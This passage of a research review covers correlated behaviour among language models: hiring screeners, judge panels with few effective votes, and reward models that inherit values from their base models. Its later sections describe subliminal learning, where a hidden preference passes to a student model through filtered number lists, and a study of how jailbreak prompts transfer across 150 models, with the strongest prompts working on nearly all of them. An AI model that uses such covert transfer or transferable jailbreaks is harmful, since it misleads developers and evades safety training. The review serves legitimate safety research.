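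A shared algorithm may also make discrimination easier to find. In the pymetrics study, researchers could compare 1,746 positions because one vendor held the records. Across all applications, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US guidelines call for scrutiny when the ratio is below 0.8. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell below that threshold for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin.

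Gaming is a more serious concern for language models. Hedden and Raghavan discuss an earlier model in which tricks work best when there is only one evaluation to target, because a trick raises one score while real improvement raises them all. They reply that applicants can also game a single firm's algorithm and that an average of many algorithms would be harder to game. Both points are fair, but the résumé study suggests that a trick can take little effort. An applicant only needs a language model to rewrite a paragraph, and if employers share a screener, the rewrite could help with all of them.

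### When models have a reason to differ

How similarly two models act depends partly on whether the task gives them a reason to match or to differ. Ballestero and colleagues use "primary monoculture" for models' agreement without any such reason, and "strategic monoculture" for changes in agreement in response to incentives. They asked people and 16 language models open-ended questions, such as naming a city or a letter of the alphabet. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others had to match, or avoid matching, an unseen partner of the same kind.

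| Task | People who gave the same answer | Copies of one model that gave the same answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% |

When they had no reason to match or differ, all 16 models agreed with copies of themselves more often than people agreed with one another. The models agreed more when they had reason to match and less when they had reason to differ, so their agreement in one setting isn't a reliable guide to another. But they were much better at matching than at differing. Their written reasoning often included the right strategy for differing, such as choosing something obscure, but two copies that reason alike may choose the same obscure answer.

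Pairing different models reduced agreement in every task, as did raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random. Having a model list many valid answers and pick one at random also helped it differ from its partner. None of these changes made the models as good at differing as people. Telling a model whether its partner was an identical copy or a person changed its written reasoning but had little effect on the results.

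Naming cities is a very different task from judging applicants, and employers who make a screener more random may also make it less accurate. They also need a reason to want judgments that differ from their rivals'. They have one in the CV-and-letter example, because the two sources are equally accurate and a firm gains by using the one its rival ignores. They have no such reason in our first illustration, where the shared algorithm is more accurate and each firm does better by using it even when its rival does too.

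## A panel of nine judges with two effective votes

People who don't trust a single judge model often ask several, preferably from different companies, and take the majority verdict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how much this helps, using nine judges from seven families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Maverick and Scout, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Newer models have since replaced most of them.

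The main task was language inference, in which a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli used 1,000 items from the MNLI dataset, each with labels from 100 people, and counted the most common human label as correct. Another 1,000 items came from SNLI, which has the same task, and 1,000 from AlphaNLI, where the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations.

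### Why a majority vote needs independent errors

On MNLI, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their combined vote was right on only 72.0% of the items. If nine judges each had that average accuracy and made unrelated mistakes, their combined vote would be right on about 94.5%. At least five of them would be right on 87% of the items, which is always enough to win, and four correct votes can also win if the other five are split between the two wrong labels. Kohli's simulation, which allowed for each judge's habits and for how much people disagreed about each item, gave 94.0%.

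The panel fell short because its members tended to be wrong about the same items. The cost shows up in the variance of the panel's average vote, which measures how much that average is subject to chance. If one vote has variance v, the average of k votes has variance v/k when the errors are unrelated. If the errors of each pair of judges have correlation φ, the variance is

v/k × (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The number of effective votes, n, is the number of independent votes that would have the same variance. Setting the expression equal to v/n gives

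n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation φ between judges' errors was 0.391 across the 36 pairs, so the panel has n = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes. Adding judges with equally correlated errors cannot raise n above 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes.

Nine effective votes is too high a target, because even judges with nothing in common tend to fail on the same hard items. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items that people found about equally hard, a correlation of 0.06 remained. The formula then gives about six effective votes. The panel had about two, so it lost roughly four to shared mistakes that human disagreement doesn't explain.

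### What effective votes leave out

A high number of effective votes doesn't make a panel accurate. Nine coin flips count as nine effective votes.

Panels with the same accuracy and correlation can also have very different prospects. Suppose judges choose between two options and are right 80% of the time. Here are two ways that could happen:

- Uneven difficulty: the judges are always right on half of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest.
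- A tempting mistake: the judges are right 90% of the time on four questions in five, but only 40% of the time on the fifth.

Both give an error correlation of 0.25, but with uneven difficulty a large enough panel would get nearly everything right, because on every question most judges are right. The tempting mistake would keep even a large panel from getting much beyond 80%, because on one question in five most judges are wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that a large panel's majority vote fails wherever shared causes make each voter more likely to be wrong than right.

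The nine judges on Kohli's panel seem to have been drawn to many of the same mistakes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. They gave the same verdict on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. With independent errors, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. Chen found a similar pattern in mathematics, where 67 models all missed the same 17 of 330 problems, more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict.

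### Counting the votes differently

Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, which asks judges to pick the better of two answers and has a fixed answer key.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy expected from independent judges | Majority vote | Best single judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 2.18 | 94.0% | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 91.7% | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 96.3% | 88.7% | 91.2% |
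| RewardBench | 1.99 | 99.5% | 92.7% | 95.5% |

More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%, probably because it treats agreement as a sign of reliability even when the judges agree on a mistake. Giving more weight to judges that had done well on other items raised accuracy to only 72.2%. Weights that also accounted for the correlations raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

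Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' output more random all left the number of effective votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 1.94 and cut the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

The Colombian law benchmark gave a similar result with 15 models. Their majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* also reports that for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. That figure is weak evidence for the conclusion, because 15 random guessers choosing among four options would do just as well.

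### Whether mixing companies restores independence

If models from the same family share mistakes, a panel with one judge per company should do better. Kohli's data allow a small test of this, since the panel included two OpenAI models and two Meta models. Chen's study of frontier models allows a larger test, as does *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026), which tested 17 models from eight families on questions about images. In the last two columns of the table, we calculate how many effective votes nine judges would have if every pair had the correlation shown.

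| Material | Correlation within families | Correlation across families | Votes, nine judges from one family | Votes, nine judges from nine families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language inference (Kohli) | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Standard tests (Chen) | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Hard exam questions (Chen) | 0.40 | 0.38 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| Images (Bugaud) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Models from the same family share more mistakes, but replacing them all with unrelated models adds at most about a third of an effective vote. The three most correlated pairs in Kohli's panel each combined models from different companies: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the remaining seven had 1.93 effective votes, compared with 2.09 for an average group of seven. Strong models tend to make similar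 mistakes, so choosing the best model from every company can make a panel less independent.

Using more than one model seems to matter more than choosing models from different companies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had about 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Across four datasets, the errors in two answers from the same model correlated at 0.73 to 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Models from the same family did not make measurably more similar errors than models from different families.

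In the largest study of shared mistakes so far, Kim and colleagues compared 349 open models. A shared base architecture made two models' wrong answers match 7.6 percentage points more often, a slightly larger effect than that of a shared company. But even when two models had neither in common, their answers matched about 40% of the time when both were wrong.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well the résumé fit the job description in 1,800 pairs. They rated a subset of the pairs themselves and subtracted their ratings from the models' scores to measure the models' errors. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the errors had a correlation of 0.65, and coming from the same company made no clear difference. This correlation probably overstates the models' similarity, because a mistake in a human rating adds the same apparent error to both models.

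### Twenty employers with different models

Mixing models helped job applicants more than these small differences suggest. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, every employer ranked the same résumés for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75 to the 20th power). If all 20 used the same model, they would all reject the same 75%. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview.

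A panel reaches the right verdict only if most of its judges are right, but an applicant needs only one employer's model to accept them. Even highly correlated models can therefore give many applicants a second chance. Somewhat more applicants were shut out when employers were limited to one company's models, or to each company's latest model, but far fewer than when all employers shared a single model. Some of the remaining 20% may have been poor candidates.

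The researchers then simulated a market in which each employer hired one person. With a single shared model, applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they wanted, as Peng and Garg's theory predicts. But the applicants whom human raters scored highest were less likely to be hired than when employers used different models. Employers did best with the latest models, whose accuracy outweighed their tendency to agree with one another more than randomly chosen models did.

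A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely when they all used the same model.

### Similar answers to open-ended requests

The evidence so far comes mostly from tasks with a correct answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a product description. For each of 100 such requests, they collected 50 responses from each of 25 models. They then used an embedding model, which turns text into numbers representing its meaning, to score how similar the responses were, with identical texts scoring 1.

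Responses from a single model were very repetitive, with an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses from different models were almost as similar to each other, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with a Qwen model and 0.81 with GPT-4o, although the three come from different companies. OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's commercial Qwen models were unusually similar even to models outside their own families. The researchers suggest shared data or training on other models' outputs as possible causes, but they couldn't test either.

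These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two unrelated answers to the same request would be. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas still scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real. Neither team collected human answers for comparison, so it is unclear whether people's answers would be much more varied.

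The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. When Schaeffer and colleagues repeated it with 15 newer models, 80.5% of the responses compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt could make the responses more varied.

Jiang and colleagues also compared the scores of judges and reward models with ratings from 25 people per response. The scores followed the human average less closely when people disagreed or when the responses were about equally good. A second opinion would be most useful for choosing between good answers of similar quality, but the study didn't measure whether the judges made the same mistakes in those cases.

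### When people disagree about the right answer

A serious objection to Kohli's correct labels is that they are only the labels the most people chose, and people often disagreed. At least 80% of people agreed on the label for only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. If 45 people choose one label, 40 choose another and 15 choose the third, the label with 40 votes is defensible. But if all nine judges pick it, the formula counts nine identical mistakes.

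This probably explains many of the 51 items that every judge got wrong. Of these, 36 were in the third of the dataset where people disagreed most, and on 22 the "correct" label had less than half of the human votes. But it doesn't explain the small number of effective votes, because the panel still had only 2.67 on the 179 items where people largely agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, where no human vote decides the answer.

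*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) avoids the problem by not choosing one correct label. It compares the share of 32 judges that chose each label with the share of people who did, on the same three datasets. It then calculates how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human split equally well. On MNLI, the average squared error was 0.454 for one person's label, 0.227 for two people's labels and 0.197 for the 32 judges, so the panel was worth 2.3 people. It was worth 3.8 on SNLI and 3.4 on AlphaNLI.

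When each item is assumed to have a single correct label, the same 32 judges have between 1.97 and 2.23 effective votes. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, but the panel clearly looks somewhat better when ambiguity is allowed for. Adding more judges would hardly help, since extrapolation suggests that an unlimited panel would be equivalent to between 2.4 and 4.0 people.

The objection has more force against the comparison with human raters. Kohli estimates that a human panel would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the models. The estimate comes from drawing ten human labels at random for each item, not from following ten real people. It also favors people by design, because the most common human label is treated as correct, so individual people can be wrong but people as a group cannot, while the models can be wrong as a group.

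Forecasting allows a fairer comparison because forecasts can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* compares the 0.77 error correlation among its three models with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At those levels, three models count as about 1.2 independent votes, and three people count as 1.9 to 2.5. The comparison is rough because the human range comes from earlier work on other questions. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.96, for stock-trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, so the three models together count as 1.03 independent votes.

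An imperfect human standard can also make judges look better than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found that judges often appear to match or surpass people when researchers merge the labels of raters who disagree.

### What a diverse panel can still do

A panel can be useful even if it doesn't beat its best member, because an evaluator seldom knows in advance which judge is best. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate judge on SNLI and RewardBench, but on MNLI it scored 68.3% and the panel scored 72.0%. The panel also beat its average member there by 4.5 percentage points.

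The main case for panels comes from *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024), which combined three small models from different companies, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, and compared their verdicts with human ones. Its results are stronger than Kohli's description of them, which is that a panel beats the average judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the panel scored 0.763 on one set of questions, while its best member scored 0.749 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. The panel narrowly beat its best member on a second set and narrowly lost to it on a third. It also came closest to human voters' ranking on Chatbot Arena, at less than a seventh of GPT-4's cost.

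The panel's leads over its best member are small, and GPT-4's poor result depended partly on its prompt, since adding an instruction not to overthink raised its score from 0.627 to 0.725. The question-answering judges also had a reference answer to check against, which would have prevented many of the mistakes that Kohli's judges shared. That may be why the panel did better here, though no one has tested this.

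The three judges were about equally good, which probably also helped. Chen formed every possible group of three from 15 models and found that, on hard exam questions, the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. When Chen instead chose models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average.

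Choosing judges for their differences can help a little more. Li, Yu and Li started with the most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them with less accurate judges that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points. But they chose the new panels from thousands of possible ones and measured the gain on the same items they used to choose them, so some of the gain is probably luck.

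Bugaud tried giving each family a single vote. This produced the right answer on 26% of the questions where the usual vote had overruled a correct answer from the best model. But those questions were only 2.5% of the total, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points on the easy questions, which made up nearly half. By our calculation, the gains and losses roughly cancel. A more elaborate method, which trained a classifier to choose among the candidate answers, improved accuracy on all three image benchmarks by 0.6 to 2.5 points.

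Diverse panels are more useful against favoritism than against shared mistakes. In one of the tests by Verga and colleagues, each judge scored its own model more generously than the other judges did. Averaging reduces this bonus: if one of three judges adds 6 points for its own family and the other two add nothing, the average rises by only 2. On another set of questions, the panel's errors varied much less from one graded model to the next than any single judge's did. However, averaging can't remove a preference that all the judges share.

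## Reward models that inherit values from their base

If the judges on a panel were all trained from the same base model, a preference they share may come from pretraining rather than from their training as judges. This is easier to check in reward models than in ordinary judges, because several developers have trained different base models into reward models using much the same human preference data.

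### What a reward model does

A reward model reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, its estimate of how much people would like the response. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

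If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the reward model predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. Training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the labels. Developers then use the scores to train an assistant, to pick the best of several responses or to filter data.

Scoring a response requires understanding it, and tens of thousands of comparisons are far too few to teach a network language. Developers therefore start from an existing language model, usually one that has already been post-trained. They replace the part that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number, then train the result on the comparisons. The rest of the network starts this training with everything it learned earlier.

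### "Love" and "Freedom"

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten public reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies held about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2. One developer had trained a reward model from each base on the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

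The base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the ten models ranked the tokens. This probably overstates the base model's own contribution, because models close together on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, also ranked tokens similarly. When Christian and colleagues considered base model, developer, size and leaderboard rank together, rank accounted for nearly all of the effect otherwise attributed to the base model. The two are hard to separate because the three highest-ranked models all used Gemma 2 27B, and a good base may contribute to a high rank.

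The main evidence comes from a sequel, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which tested the same ten models, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3. It used 27 wordings of a prompt asking for the best thing in the world and 27 of one asking for the worst. The models scored only words from two dictionaries compiled by psychologists, not their whole vocabularies. The first dictionary supplied 263 words for agency (achieving one's own goals) and communion (forming and keeping relationships). The researchers used rankings to compare the models because scores from different reward models aren't comparable. In the 2025 study, one model averaged −30 across its vocabulary and another averaged 17.

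For the "best thing" prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words such as "love" and "friends" higher. Both differences reversed for the "worst thing" prompts, so the rankings depended on the question as well as the words.

The effect sizes were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the two groups' averages differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. If the rankings followed a bell curve, a random ranking from the group with the higher average would exceed one from the other group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a great deal. The preference is also only relative, because both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models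 averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

The second dictionary, with 2,040 words for moral concerns such as care and authority, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher for "best thing" and lower for "worst thing" than Llama-based models did, as we'd expect if they valued care more. But they also ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher for both questions, and Llama-based models did the same with authority words. Ranking a word higher for both questions is weak evidence of what a model values. Familiarity might partly explain these results, since the 2025 study found that reward models often scored common words higher even after adjusting for how positive the words were.

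Ten models are also a small sample, and they differ in more than their base. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones has more than 8 billion. Differences between developers are less of a worry, because every developer of a Gemma-based model in the sample also made one from Llama.

### The same split in the base models

If the reward models got these preferences from their base models, the base models should also assign high probability to different words. Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked the agency words higher for "best thing" and Gemma ranked the communion words higher, and the pattern reversed for "worst thing". The split appeared in both the post-trained assistants and the base models that Meta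 and Google built them from. This is the best evidence that the difference begins in pretraining.

They also compared the two models across all the tokens that their vocabularies share. Their method uses a result from the theory of training with rewards:

probability after training = probability before × e^(β × reward) / constant

Here β sets how strongly the reward changes the model. We can also solve the equation for the reward that would be needed to turn Gemma into Llama by this kind of training. Apart from constants, that reward is the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability for a word to Gemma's.

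This ratio alone gives too much weight to answers that both models are very unlikely to give. Suppose Llama gives "Freedom" a probability of 60% and Gemma gives it 5%. The ratio is 12, and its natural logarithm is 2.5. A code fragment with a probability of one in a million in Llama and one in a billion in Gemma gets a higher value, 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each logarithm by the average of the two probabilities. "Freedom" then scores 0.81, and the code fragment scores almost zero. To check the method, they trained a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, and the measure correctly identified all ten.

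Of the 85,517 tokens that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B share, "Freedom" most distinguished Llama, while "Love" ranked second for Gemma, after a formatting mark. The researchers had looked for agency and communion words in their earlier tests, but here the same two words ranked at or near the top without anyone choosing them in advance.

"Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of post-trained Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, and the gap generally grew with model size. Larger models may put more of their probability on a single top answer, which would widen the gap even if their values were no stronger. The 21 comparisons used only the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

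### Training on identical comparisons

To rule out other differences between the reward models, Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same data with the same settings. One dataset, Skywork, had about 77,000 human preference comparisons. They also drew samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a second dataset, Unified Feedback. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 training steps and had it score its whole vocabulary for the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

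With the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next three. It stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training and never closed. Training on human preferences moved the models closer together. The Gemma-based model raised its score for "choice" and lowered its scores for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

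The amount of data mattered more than its source. Christian and colleagues estimate that mitigating the difference between the Gemma and Llama reward models took about 100,000 comparisons or more. That figure didn't hold when they repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 3B. The Qwen-based reward model leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and it still differed from both of the others after about 100,000 comparisons. With the Skywork data, those differences didn't narrow at all.

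Two public reward models, one built on Gemma and one on Llama, still had very different preferences after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a method designed to preserve each base model's ability to write, which may also have preserved its preferences.

The training method may also have helped preserve the preferences in the controlled runs. Christian and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original network and trains a small add-on. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, cite earlier work in which models trained with LoRA forgot less of what they already knew than models trained with full fine-tuning, which changes the whole network. Full fine-tuning might therefore close the gap with fewer comparisons.

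Another limitation is that both models had already been through their developers' post-training when the experiment began. The controlled runs show that the starting model matters when everything else is equal, but they can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of Meta's or Google's post-training. The evidence for separating them comes from the word probabilities of the two base models.

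### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can also acquire a preference from another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to it. In the original experiment on "subliminal learning", Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded outputs that contained anything but numbers and trained a student on the rest. When asked for its favorite animal, the student often said owls. The students in *Preference Leakage* had copied their teachers' answers, which had a recognizable style, but a list of numbers has no style that a reader could notice.

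Cloud and colleagues concluded that the effect requires teacher and student to share a base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarizes two reasons. First, students didn't pick up the preference from teachers that had started from different random weights. Second, in theory, if two networks start from the same weights, then under certain conditions training one to imitate the other's output on any subject moves it toward the other in general.

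*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more concrete explanation. An instruction to love cats shifts a network's internal activity in a particular direction. This shift makes the model talk about cats and slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student model learning to reproduce those numbers can do so by learning the same shift, which makes it talk about cats too. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher model while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. The same direction would mean something else in a different network, so the numbers should have little effect on it.

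The 2026 evidence suggests that sharing a base model makes the transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. Tang and colleagues used small open models and could control what the teacher and student had in common. They counted a run as successful if the student gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any of the comparison students did, which had learned from numbers written by teachers without the preference. The last column of the table covers only successful runs.

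| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in the animal's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, pretraining data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

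These results are too consistent to be due to chance, but transfer between different models was usually weak or absent. Most of the strongest cases in Pythia also came after training long enough to damage the students' general language ability. In OLMo, sharing only the starting weights gave no advantage over sharing neither weights nor pretraining data, although transfer within a single model was again the strongest.

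Tang and colleagues found much more transfer between different models when the student was trained on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. A preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. But much of this transfer wasn't hidden, because the training signal included the teacher's probability for the word "bear". When the researchers left animal names out of the signal, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one.

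Preferences also transfer between model families more easily through ordinary prose than through numbers. Feng and colleagues attribute this to faint traces of the preference that remain in the text after filtering. People and language models can often find these traces by reading it.

### Whether the effect comes from one training method

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that subliminal learning is mostly a side effect of LoRA. They varied the rank of the LoRA add-on, which determines how many parameters it has. Transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent when they trained the whole network.

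Feng and colleagues showed that this pattern depended on using the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference best. With 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest add-on named cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully retrained student. But with 500,000 lists, the fully retrained student also acquired a strong preference for cats. Repeating a small set of lists many times did not have the same effect as adding new ones. Tang and colleagues also found transfer with full retraining in a small Pythia model, so LoRA makes subliminal learning easier but can't be its only cause.

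Nief and colleagues' second finding, which is harder to dismiss, is that the acquired preference often appeared only when the student was given the same system prompt as in training. In one case, a Qwen model named wolves about 50% of the time with that prompt but only 13% of the time with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. A preference this dependent on context may never appear when someone uses the model for another purpose.

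Subliminal learning suggests that a preference added to one model can spread more easily to models from the same base than to other models, if they train on its output. It isn't evidence that models from one base already share a preference. It also works only through training, so it is very different from influencing a finished model with a single message.

### From one word to a decision

The reward-model experiments support the claim that models built from the same base share measurable preferences that later training doesn't easily remove. But naming the greatest thing in the world is very different from judging two answers about a late delivery. A preference between "Love" and "Freedom" has little bearing on that judgment, and differences in accuracy or clarity could easily outweigh it. The 2025 study found similar patterns when it searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens,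 but those weren't realistic responses either.

Evidence from full responses points to a small effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on 4,800 answers written by 24 language models. For each of ten Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, they calculated how predictable an answer was to that model compared with the others, then checked whether the reward models scored the more predictable answers higher or lower. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some pairings of a reward model and a language model reached 0.2 to 0.4. Squaring them suggests that sensitivity to one model's style explains about 1% of the variation in reward rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases.

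Those figures include styles that a reward model penalized, so they don't measure family preference. Fein and colleagues cite a more direct result from Malik and colleagues, who found that reward models ranked responses from their own base model's lineage slightly higher on average.

Even a small inherited preference could grow during training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a reward model from the same lineage as the assistant they are training, because performance can otherwise drop significantly. The base model's preferences then enter the equation for training with rewards twice, through the assistant's starting probabilities and through the reward. Suppose an assistant begins twice as likely to answer "Love" as "Freedom", and its reward model's inherited preference doubles those odds. Under the equation, the trained assistant will be four times as likely to answer "Love"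 as "Freedom". Christian and colleagues didn't train assistants with their reward models, so the size of this effect in practice is unknown.

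## Shared weaknesses in 150 models of known ancestry

Reward models built from the same base share some preferences, but public models differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate what the base contributes. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 150 small models whose ancestry is completely known. It measures which prompts get a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse, rather than what the model prefers, but it still gives the cleanest estimate so far of how much sharing a base model makes two models behave alike.

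### How the models are related

The base models came from DataDecide, a public collection. Its developers assembled 25 pretraining datasets, which differ in sources and filtering, and pretrained three one-billion-parameter models on each. The three models trained on the same dataset differ only in random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Chang and colleagues then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, changing only the order of the examples.

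Every model answered each of 3,212 prompts written to get around refusals 20 times, and a classifier labeled each answer as a refusal or not. A model's weakness profile records, for each prompt, the share of answers in which the model did not refuse. If two models fail on the same prompts, their profiles correlate closely.

With only 20 answers per prompt, chance keeps even identical models from correlating perfectly. The researchers corrected for this with a standard formula:

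corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of profile 1 × reliability of profile 2)

Reliability is how well half of a model's answers predict the other half, adjusted to the full 20 answers. For example, if both reliabilities are 0.95, an observed correlation of 0.77 becomes 0.81 after correction.

The table gives the corrected correlations and two measures of how well individual weaknesses carry over from one model to another. For the middle column, the researchers took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and compared how often they worked on the other. The last column shows how many of the prompts that worked at least 90% of the time on the first model also did so on the second.

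| What the two models share | Correlation of weakness profiles | Success of the best prompts, relative to the first model | Reliable weaknesses in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 99.4% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining data only | 0.811 | 93.1% | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 91.9% | 58.7% |

Sharing a pretraining run affected the correlation between models' weaknesses far more than sharing data did. A new run on the same data lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 datasets. Data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, explaining about half of the variation between models.

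The profiles were so distinctive that the researchers could match the first version of each of the 75 base models to its second version. Using 50 random prompts, they found the right match 98% of the time. When they tried to identify only the dataset behind an unfamiliar run, they were right in 24 of 50 cases, compared with two expected by chance.

Repeating a run exactly didn't reproduce its weaknesses. The team pretrained one model twice more from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order, so that only the hardware, the software and tiny differences in computation could vary. The resulting models correlated at 0.844 with the original's models and with each other, only slightly above the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset. Sharing only the starting weights or only the data order made no detectable difference. So the shared weaknesses seem to belong to one particular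 trained network and not to the recipe behind it. (Tang and colleagues found that sharing starting weights did help hidden preferences pass between Pythia models, but that was a test of training one model on another's output.)

### The strongest prompts work on nearly all of them

The middle column of the table suggests that the best prompts would lose only 7% to 8% of their effect on a model from another run. If they worked on one model 90% of the time, they would still work on the other about 83% or 84% of the time. Mixing base models to contain a bad message would therefore remove most of the close resemblance between agents but little of the best prompts' effect.

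This is compatible with the drop in correlation because the correlation covers all 3,212 prompts. Two models can respond differently to many prompts of middling strength and still both fail on the strongest. The ranking of the strongest prompts changes, however. Chang and colleagues sorted some of the prompts into 91 groups. The group that worked best on one model was also the best on another 67% of the time if the two models shared a run, but 27% of the time if they shared only the data.

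Much of the agreement between unrelated runs comes from prompts that work well or poorly against all the models. For 1,212 prompts assembled from recurring parts, the researchers estimated how much each part contributed to a prompt's success on a given model, then subtracted those contributions. This widened the gap in correlation between model pairs that shared a run and pairs that shared only data from 0.210 to 0.525.

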